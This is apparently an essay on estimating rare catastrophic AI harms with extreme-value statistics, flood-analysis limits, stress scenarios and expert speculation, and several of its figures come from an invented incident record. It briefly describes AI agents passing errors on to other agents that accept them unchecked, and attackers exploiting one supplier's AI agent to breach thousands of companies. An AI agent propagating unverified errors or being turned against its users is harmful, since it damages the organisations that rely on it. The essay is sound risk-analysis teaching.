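A ceiling matters much more for averages, particularly when the fitted tail has an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, faced this problem with data on 565 armed conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They rescaled deaths to the 2015 world population, so a war that killed 1% of humanity at the time counts as 72 million deaths.

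To fit an unbounded tail to a bounded quantity, they first stretched the scale. If H is the world population of 7.2 billion, u is the threshold and y is the rescaled number of deaths, the transformed value is

φ(y) = u − H·log((H − y)/(H − u)).

The transformation hardly changes small values, turning 10 million deaths into 10.007 million. It turns half the world's population, 3.6 billion, into about 5 billion, and the whole population into infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a GPD to the transformed exceedances and then converted the result back to deaths. The GPD can therefore have a shape parameter above 1 while the converted distribution ends at H and has a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean.

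With a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. A threshold of 50,000 also gave a satisfactory fit, with a shadow mean of 36.8 million deaths per conflict, compared with a recorded average of 12.8 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) includes another version of the analysis, also with a threshold of 50,000, which gives a ξ of 1.87 and a mean of 41.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 11.2 million.

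As with the heaviest cyber tails, the recorded average is probably too low. But the shadow mean depends heavily on extrapolation. No recorded conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population, yet with the parameters for the 145,000 threshold, about 60% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts deadlier than that. Raising H to 9 billion increases the mean by only about 10%, so the exact ceiling matters less than the assumption that the same curve continues up to it.

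The transformation also thins the tail very little below the ceiling. It lowers the chance of a death toll above 10% of the world's population by about 3% compared with a GPD that has no ceiling, above 50% by 19%, and above 90% by 45%. About one in 900 conflicts above the threshold would kill more than 90% of the population. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia, whereas a modern one could spread everywhere. That is a good reason not to take comfort from the past, but it also means that the old wars had a much lower ceiling than H and that the process has changed since.

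Taleb lists two other ways to cap a Pareto tail. The first cuts the tail off at the ceiling and spreads the excess probability over the values below it, and the second moves all the excess probability to the ceiling. With the same war parameters, the first would give a mean about 30% lower than the transformation does, and the second a mean about 13% higher.

### What five years without a catastrophe rule out

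Now suppose that a second kind of cause produces only losses of $25 billion or more, at an average rate of r a year. Its events would add to those from the ordinary tail, so the total rate would be the fitted rate plus r. The invented record contains no such event, and the largest r that is reasonably compatible with this takes three steps to find:

1. If the events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in five years is exp(−5r).
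2. Setting this to 5% gives r = −ln(0.05)/5 = 3.0/5, or about 0.6 a year. At any higher rate, such a quiet record would have had less than a 5% chance.
3. The fitted rate is one in 31,000 years, or 0.000032 a year. Dividing 0.6 by this gives about 19,000.

At the 95% level, the record is therefore compatible with catastrophes 19,000 times as frequent as the fit implies. Even if catastrophes were much less frequent than that, they would still dominate the result.

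| Rate of the second cause | Chance of no such event in five years | Return period of a $25 billion loss, both causes together |
|---|---|---|
| none | more than 99.9% | 31,000 years |
| 0.0001 a year | 99.95% | 7,600 years |
| 0.001 a year | 99.5% | 970 years |
| 0.01 a year | 95% | 100 years |
| 0.1 a year | 61% | 10 years |
| 0.6 a year | 5% | 1.7 years |

The figure of 0.6 is only an upper bound, and the calculation gives no reason to think the rate is high. The bound assumes that the second cause could have operated throughout the five years. If AI systems became capable enough only in the last year, or attackers adopted the method only then, the bound rises to 3 a year. If the cause first becomes possible next year, the record puts no bound on its rate.

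A longer record can rule out longer return periods, but the gain is slow. Kagan and Jackson applied the same reasoning to the Tohoku coast, where on one reading of the historical evidence no magnitude 9 earthquake struck between 869 and 2011. Those 1,142 years without one are enough to reject only return periods shorter than about 382 years.

Carpenter and colleagues build this problem into their model by dividing possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. A tail fit uses only the first group. Expert judgment can cover the second, and it can differ greatly from a fit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. A 10% chance in five years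 corresponds to a rate of 0.02 a year, about 660 times the fitted rate for the $25 billion loss. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the survey defined "catastrophic" across several kinds of harm and the loss record is invented. But five years of real data without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of 0.02 a year, because at that rate there is a 90% chance of seeing none.

### Sudden jumps

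*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a theoretical paper by Elija Perrier, describes one way a second cause could arise. In Perrier's model, a quantity *a*, such as the resources behind an AI system or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. The system stays near a safe state, with zero loss, as long as *a* is below a critical value. If *a* exceeds that value, the system moves to a different state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one.

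The paper's two versions of the model need different assumptions to produce a heavy tail. In the first, the new state is farthest away when a has only just passed the critical value. If a passes it by d, the distance is proportional to d^(−m) and the loss is the distance to the power p. A loss larger than y then requires a to land within about y^(−1/(mp)) of the critical value. If a is about equally likely to land anywhere in that range, the losses have a Pareto tail with ξ = mp, even if a itself has an ordinary distribution. But this version requires unlimited damage just past the critical value and less damage further on, which is hard to picture for most AI harms.

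The second version is Perrier's worked example, a standard form from catastrophe theory called a fold. In this version, the distance grows as the square root of d, so a large loss requires a to go far past the critical value. The losses therefore have a heavy tail only if a already has one, which a normally distributed a does not. The model illustrates how years of observations below a critical value could contain no information about the losses above it, but Perrier uses no data, so it isn't evidence that a jump is likely in any actual AI system.

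### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that "dragon kings" are common in nature and society. These are extreme events that arise from a different mechanism than the smaller events around them and are larger or more frequent than a fit to the smaller events would predict. When engineers load a composite material, for example, the energies of its small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it.

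Stock market crashes are another of his examples. A one-day fall of 10% happens about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet markets around the world have had many crashes of that size within a few decades. Sornette argues that losses temporarily stop being independent because investors imitate one another and falling prices trigger more selling. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that extreme market declines happen 10 to 100 times as often as an extrapolation from ordinary declines predicts.

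In Sornette's theory, a system of many interacting parts follows a power law at all sizes when the links between the parts are weak or the parts differ a lot. When the links are strong and the parts are alike, they begin to act together, and a separate group of very large events appears. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment by Osorio and colleagues that Sornette reviews, because the researchers changed the strength of the links directly. They gave rats a drug that makes brain cells excite one another more strongly. In nine rats on a low dose, the energies of seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, a cluster of very large seizures also appeared above the power law. An analyst with data only from the low dose would have had no reason to expect that cluster.

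The evidence for other dragon kings is weaker. Sornette writes that there is no single method for identifying them and that an analyst may need to try several measures of size. Trying several makes it easier to find an apparent dragon king by chance. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) also notes that dragon kings are hard to tell apart from ordinary large events. Earthquakes are the most disputed example. Some seismologists find an excess of large earthquakes on individual faults, but Sornette acknowledges that others attribute the excess to the way their colleagues divided up the map. Kagan and Jackson reject the idea that faults have characteristic earthquakes and cite other seismologists who blame that idea for the low estimates at Tohoku.

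AI systems could plausibly meet Sornette's conditions. Their parts are alike if thousands of companies rely on the same few models, and strongly linked if those companies' AI agents act on one another's output. Meeting these conditions wouldn't prove that a separate group of catastrophes exists, but it would make it riskier to assume that there isn't one.

### Catastrophes that killed at least 0.1% of humanity

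A longer history of large events offers a rough check on whether harms with different causes can follow one law. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, compiled 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labor and three natural disasters. For events that lasted less than a decade, he estimated how the yearly rate since 1500 varies with the share of the population killed.

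| Share of world population killed | Estimated rate | Rate if frequency were inversely proportional to the share |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1% | 0.08 a year | 0.2 a year |
| at least 1% | 0.02 a year | 0.02 a year |
| at least 10% | 0.002 a year | 0.002 a year |

The frequency of catastrophes is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed when that share is at least 1%, which means a tail index of 1. Smaller catastrophes are rarer than this predicts. Steinhardt suggests that less severe events may be underreported or that the true distribution may be lognormal.

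An analyst who had only the smaller events would have missed the bend and overestimated the rate of larger ones. The rate falls by a factor of four between 0.1% and 1%. If it fell by the same factor again, catastrophes that kill 10% would occur 0.005 times a year, 2.5 times Steinhardt's estimate. That is a small error for a tenfold extrapolation, but Steinhardt's estimate is itself uncertain, since a rate of 0.002 a year implies only about one event since 1500.

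In these data, wars, famines and epidemics together come close to a power law above 1%, despite their different causes. This also weakens a common argument for extrapolation, because it shows that a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not proof of a single mechanism. The historical rate implies about a 5% chance in 25 years of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, as past drivers of catastrophe could. Against this, he notes that no earlier technology has by itself caused a catastrophe on this scale.

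### When extrapolation has a good case

Extrapolation is most defensible when large events begin as small ones and keep growing. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains that the Pareto distribution is the only one that looks the same at every scale. This suggests that a single mechanism produces events of all sizes, and in this view a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one but continues for longer.

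For earthquakes, physical evidence as well as a straight line suggests that the largest events follow the same law as smaller ones. Kagan and Jackson found the same relationship between rupture length and magnitude from moderate earthquakes up to the largest. They then extrapolated from the 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more that struck the Tohoku area from 1977 to 2010, the largest of which had a magnitude of 7.7. They estimated a return period of 300 to 370 years for magnitude 9, which is nearly 100 times as large in moment. Two other research groups suggested 260 to 880 years and 500 to 1,000 years, which agree with the extrapolation to within a factor of about three.

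Kagan and Jackson made this calculation after the 2011 earthquake, though with data from before it. They knew the slope from a worldwide catalog of more than 33,000 earthquakes, and they knew from the movement of the plates that the corner lies above magnitude 9. An analyst of AI harms lacks such evidence. The plates also move at almost the same speed from one century to the next, whereas AI systems and their uses change every year.

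The closest equivalent for AI is harm spreading through a network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one AI agent's error can pass to a second agent that accepts it as valid, then to a third, often with broader consequences at each step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares such effects to power blackouts and flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes.

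But even a single mechanism doesn't guarantee a single power law. In the simplest model of spread, each affected organization passes the fault on to m others on average. The sizes of the resulting cascades depend sharply on m:

- At m = 0.9, the sizes follow a power law up to about 200 organizations and then taper off.
- At m = 0.99, the taper begins only at about 20,000.
- At m = 1, the power law has no taper, and its ξ is 2.
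- At m = 1.1, about 18% of cascades keep growing until they run out of organizations to reach. These are dragon kings.

An analyst would struggle to tell these cases apart from a record of a few dozen cascades, none larger than 50 organizations. The value of m can also change, since more reliable agents would lower it and more connections between them would raise it.

### Which AI-enabled harms could qualify

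For a given kind of harm, an analyst can ask whether the largest recorded event could have become a thousand times larger just by continuing.

| Harm | How a much larger event would come about | Case for one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that spread between AI agents | The same cascade continues | Good while agents accept one another's output unchecked |
| Deepfake scams | The same scheme reaches more victims | Good up to the size at which banks and police step in |
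| Ransomware spread through shared software | The attack reaches more customers of one supplier | Good up to the customer base of the largest supplier |
| Crashes involving driver assistance | A fault or attack affects a whole fleet at once | Weak, because ordinary crashes involve a few vehicles |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | A change to a model harms many users at once | Weak, because recorded cases usually concern one person |
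| A biological attack planned with AI | An attacker succeeds for the first time | None, unless the record contains smaller attacks of the same kind |

The harms in the first three rows can grow by repetition. Even for these harms, automation could remove limits that have kept them small so far, such as the number of people a criminal group needs to run its scams.

The analyst can also check whether small and large events on record have the same causes. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, made a similar comparison for factual errors by 21 open-weight language models, rated for severity from 0 to 4. Failures to retrieve a fact correctly made up 71% of the least severe errors, while fabrications made up 39% of the most severe. Wang also fitted the seismologists' law for earthquake magnitudes to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The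 predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The slope of the law was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more frequent on the hard ones. The ratings have an upper limit and don't measure actual harm, but the experiment suggests that the frequency of events may change under new conditions even when the shape of the tail stays the same.

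If only some harms pass these checks, the analyst should fit the tail to those alone, which leaves less data. Suppose 20 of the 50 invented exceedances pass and Hill's estimate from them is still 0.8. The 95% interval for ξ widens to between 0.45 and 1.15. With four exceedances a year instead of ten, the return period of a $25 billion loss from these causes could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 1.5 billion years.

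## Reporting the fit and using scenarios beyond its range

An estimate that could be anywhere from 1,700 to 1.5 billion years is easy to misreport, because someone can quote a single number from that range without making any arithmetic mistake. A good report of a tail fit lets readers see which choices the result depends on. It should include:

- the rules for what counts as AI-enabled harm and as one event, the start date and the reporting floor
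- every candidate threshold, with the number of exceedances and the estimate of ξ at each
- a 95% interval for the quantity readers care about, such as a return period
- the result without the largest event, and with that event's severity under a different attribution rule
- results from other families of curves that fit about as well
- any ceiling, and any prior or penalty on ξ, with the result when the analyst leaves it out
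- the largest severity for which the report gives an estimate, and the reason for stopping there.

Reporting an interval for ξ isn't enough, because few readers would guess that a range of 0.58 to 1.02 implies a return period of 2,000 to 4 million years for a $25 billion loss.

### Two reports on the same invented record

Here is a misleading report on the invented record:

> An extreme value analysis of 300 AI incidents shows that a $25 billion loss should occur about once in 31,000 years. Engineers use the same theory to design flood defenses, and the model passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

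The calculation behind it is correct, but the report gives one threshold, one family of curves and no interval. It also mentions a test that several very different curves would probably pass with only 50 losses. An analyst who wanted to alarm readers could mislead them just as easily by borrowing a tail index of 0.6 from cyber losses, which shortens the return period to 43 years.

A better report on the same invented record might read:

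> The record covers five years and 300 incidents in which the loss would not have happened without an AI system. Losses with a common cause count as one event. The record is complete down to well below $1 million. Fifty losses exceed $1 million, and the largest is $25 million. A loss of about $40 million or more should occur once in ten years on average, if the tail is pure Pareto and conditions stay the same. The 95% interval for this ten-year loss is $14 million to $110 million, and other reasonable versions of the fit give $19 million to $49 million. The fit sets no upper limit on losses and uses no prior. We give no estimate for return periods longer than ten years, which is twice the length of the record. Calculations for a $25 billion loss appear below only to show how much they disagree. None of them covers causes of harm that have not yet produced a loss.

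| Version of the fit | Estimated ξ | Ten-year loss | Return period of a $25 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50 losses (above $1 million) | 0.80 | $40 million | 31,000 years |
| Largest 35 losses (above $1.35 million) | 0.78 | $37 million | 42,000 years |
| Largest 20 losses (above $2.2 million) | 0.71 | $30 million | 130,000 years |
| Without the largest loss | 0.75 | $31 million | 74,000 years |
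| Largest loss raised to $250 million by a broader attribution rule | 0.85 | $49 million | 16,000 years |
| GPD with ξ = 0.5 | 0.50 | $20 million | 14 million years |
| Pareto with a cutoff at $250 million | 0.80 | $36 million | about 10^48 years |
| Lognormal | none | $19 million | 2.4 trillion years |

The ten-year losses differ by a factor of less than three, so an insurer could reasonably use them. The last column has no such agreement. (The threshold for the largest 20 losses was about $2.5 million earlier, when the example assumed ξ = 1.)

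### Where flood analysts stop

The ten-year limit in the better report comes from flood analysis. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns more than 350 storage dams in the western United States, has to consider floods with a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, but few of the region's river gauges have even 100 years of records. In 1999 the agency sponsored a workshop on how far each type of data can credibly support an estimate. *Hydrologic Hazard Curve Estimating Procedures* (Swain, England and colleagues, 2004) gives the resulting limits as yearly chances.

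| Data | Typical limit | Limit in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| River gauge at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| River gauges across the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Gauge and traces of ancient floods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rainfall across the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gauges and traces of ancient floods across the region | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

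The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) has the same table. *Technical Basis for Extending Flood Frequency Curves Beyond Current Consensus Limits* (Neff and Wright, 2022) has it too, but with 1 in 500 as the best case for a single gauge. This is probably a misprint, because Neff and Wright still advise against going beyond twice the length of the record, or about 1 in 200.

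The limits exist mainly because analysts can check an estimate only against data. For a single gauge, the usual rule is to extrapolate to no more than twice the length of the record, so 50 years of data support an estimate of the 100-year flood. Sediment, boulder bars and scarred trees can extend a record to about 10,000 years, but no further, because the climate before then was too different from today's. Adding gauges from elsewhere in the region helps to the extent that their records are independent and their rivers behave alike. The limits are expert judgments rather than mathematical results, and Swain and colleagues offer them as a guide to adapt to each site.

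These criteria are difficult to meet with AI harm data. A five-year record supports a return period of about ten years. Pooling the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker adds nothing, since both contain the same incidents. Older incidents help only if the AI systems of the time, and the ways people used them, resembled today's, so incidents more than a few years old may be unusable.

Flood analysts can also use evidence that no large flood occurred. If a river terrace shows no sign of flooding in 1,000 years, no flood in that time rose above it, even if the smaller ones were never measured. Similarly, a $25 billion AI loss would probably have made the news in any year, including years before the incident record begins. But a year without one is informative only if AI systems could already have caused such a loss.

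Dam engineers still need flood estimates beyond the credible limits, where Swain and colleagues call the uncertainty "very large and unquantifiable". Hydrologists make these estimates by modeling how rain and melting snow reach a river. They cap the results at the probable maximum flood, the flood that would result from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions they consider reasonably possible. The 2019 manual says that competent professionals can calculate different maximum floods for the same site, and it advises against giving that flood a probability.

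About two-thirds of the agency's dams can safely withstand the probable maximum flood, so they may need no further study of how often large floods occur. Similarly, an organization that could survive the worst plausible AI failure might not need to estimate how often severe failures occur. But that worst case is much harder to establish for AI than for a dam, because no physical model of AI harm compares with the hydrologists' model of a river.

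### Stress scenarios and bounds

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar approach in Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a framework for using test results to decide whether to deploy an AI system. An analyst uses a tail measure only if there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise the analyst reports stress scenarios and bounds, and "no tail figure is invented".

The tail measures Srivastava mentions include expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Expected shortfall is infinite if ξ is 1 or more, and the interval for ξ from the invented record includes 1. An analyst could defend an estimate of the ten-year loss from that record, but not an estimate of expected shortfall or of the return period for a $25 billion loss.

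A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists its assumptions, but doesn't need a probability. For example, suppose attackers exploit a flaw in one supplier's AI agent to break into 5,000 companies, and each company loses $5 million, for a total of $25 billion. The supplier, its customers and their insurers can then ask whether they would survive. Srivastava requires at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible harm that a system might cause, and for any system with authority to act at scale. A low expected loss doesn't remove the requirement, since the average can be small even when a disaster is possible.

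Bounds are useful when the analyst doesn't know how risks are related. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, independent failures would coincide 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, the analyst can say only that the chance of both failing is between 0% and 10%. An attack that defeats one safeguard may well defeat the other, so assuming independence could understate the risk by a factor of five.

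Srivastava notes that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions. If a stress scenario has no probability, a company or government also can't use it to decide how much to spend on prevention, or which of several scenarios to deal with first. The next two proposals are meant to supply the missing probabilities.

### Lookalike distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, by Elija Perrier, proposes starting with a distribution from a comparable process without AI, or with older automation, and adding a small chance of extreme failure. If F is the known distribution and G is a heavy-tailed one such as the GPD, the chance that the AI system's loss is at most x is

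(1 − ε)·F(x) + ε·G(x).

Experts choose ε, the share of extreme failures, and ξ, the shape of their tail. They adjust both as data on the AI system arrive.

Perrier demonstrates the method on an invented delivery business in which, for example, an AI robot picks warehouse items faster on average than people do but has a 2% chance of a very long delay. Perrier simulates the whole business with two models of how problems at one stage affect the next. When AI takes over every stage, the level that total losses exceed 5% of the time falls from 43 to 31 in one model and rises from 91 to 167 in the other. Whether AI reduces or increases large losses therefore depends on the model. The heavier tails in both models come from the assumptions, so the results aren't evidence that real AI systems have them.

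The same method can give very different answers for the invented loss record, depending on the ξ that experts choose. Suppose they decide that 1% of incidents are extreme failures, with losses that follow a pure Pareto tail from $10 million upwards. At 60 incidents a year, this gives 0.6 extreme failures a year, or three in five years, which fits the record well. The return period of a $25 billion loss is then about 10 million years if ξ is 0.5, 29,000 years if it is 0.8, and 1,100 years if it is 1.2. Halving the share of extreme failures, ε, only doubles these return periods.

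New data would correct a bad choice of ξ slowly. At 0.6 extreme failures a year, collecting 50 would take 83 years, and even 50 leave ξ very uncertain. Until then, the experts' choice acts much like a strong prior on ξ. The method is still useful for comparing assumptions, provided the analyst shows results for several values of ξ.

### Dark speculation

A tail fit avoids the simplest form of the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. But it can't account for new causes of harm. Carpenter and colleagues propose to address those with what they call dark speculation, in which one group imagines catastrophes and another puts numbers on them.

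They base this on an exercise that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has ever happened, but the exercise specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

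Dark speculation would repeat a similar exercise for AI:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe. The story should include a point at which someone could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of events that have actually happened.
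4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

A simple example illustrates the claimed advantage. Suppose the underwriters estimate that a $25 billion catastrophe occurs once every 1,000 years on average. This adds $25 million a year to the expected loss. In the pure Pareto fit to the invented record, the ten exceedances a year average $5 million each, or $50 million in total. By this estimate, an analyst who relied only on observed events would miss a third of the $75 million total expected loss.

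However, Carpenter and colleagues measure this error against the result of their own process, not against the true risk. If the true rate is one in 100,000 years, the catastrophe adds only $250,000 a year to the expected loss. The underwriters then overstate the risk by almost $25 million, while the analyst who ignored the scenario understates it by $250,000. Even if the underwriters have the cost right, their estimate is closer to the truth than zero only when their rate is less than twice the true rate. Nobody can check whether it is for catastrophes that have never happened.

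Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on imagined losses. They allow for mistakes by adding random errors to the losses, but assume these errors average zero. Underwriters who read the same frightening story could easily all err in the same direction. The Atlanta exercise doesn't resolve this problem, because it mainly asks insurers to estimate the size of the loss. Insurers have experience pricing damaged buildings and injured workers, but not estimating how often an unprecedented AI catastrophe would occur.

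The main safeguard is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a dramatic but far-fetched story a very low rate. This could reduce exaggeration, but only if the underwriters become more skeptical as the stories become more extreme. The choice of stories can also be biased, for example towards especially dramatic events or ones that resemble past events.

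If two scenarios describe versions of the same catastrophe, adding their expected losses counts some of the risk twice. When the overlap is unknown, one of the bounds in R-BED places the combined expected loss between the largest single expected loss and the sum of them all. The process also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out the heaviest tails.

Dark speculation is useful even without accurate probabilities. A detailed story can reveal a missing safeguard, and repeating the exercise can uncover causes of harm that no incident database contains. But publishing the stories could help attackers, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private.

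### What incident data can add to a scenario

An analyst can reduce the amount of guesswork by splitting a scenario into parts and finding separate evidence for each. For misuse, Srivastava writes the expected loss as

P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt and the safeguards) × average loss if the attempt succeeds.

Incident records can inform the first part even if no attempt has ever caused a catastrophe. In the scenario where attackers break into 5,000 companies through one supplier, suppose that 40 of the 300 invented incidents were attempts of this kind and that none succeeded on a large scale. That makes eight attempts a year.

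| Part of the scenario | Evidence | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Incident record | 8 a year |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Realistic tests of the supplier's safeguards | below 0.1% |
| Companies affected | The supplier's customer list | 5,000 |
| Loss per company | Average exceedance in the pure Pareto fit | $5 million |

The attempts alone do little to limit the estimate. With no successes in 40 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is 7%. At eight attempts a year, that allows almost 0.6 catastrophes a year, the same upper bound as for any type of catastrophe that didn't occur in the five years, even without data on attempts.

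Tests can lower the bound further, because a company can run thousands of them without waiting for real attacks. If the safeguards hold in 299 independent tests, the chance that an attempt succeeds is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If they hold in 2,995 tests, it is below 0.1%, and eight attempts a year would produce at most 0.008 catastrophes a year, or one in 125 years. That is far shorter than the 31,000 years in the misleading report, but it is based on evidence about the event itself rather than the shape of a fitted curve.

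The bound holds only if the tests resemble real attacks and the record includes every attempt. Failed attacks rarely make the news, so a record built from press reports is unlikely to include every attempt. If the true number of attempts is 80 a year, the bound becomes one catastrophe in 12.5 years. Company security logs would be a better source, if companies were willing to share them.

The number of attempts also changes over time. Srivastava warns that it depends on the system and its safeguards, since attackers may avoid a well-protected supplier or rush to one with a known weakness. Carpenter and colleagues expect attacks to cluster after someone discovers a new exploit. An average of eight a year could come from several quiet years and one with 30 attempts. An analyst should give the dates the count covers and repeat the calculation with many more attempts.
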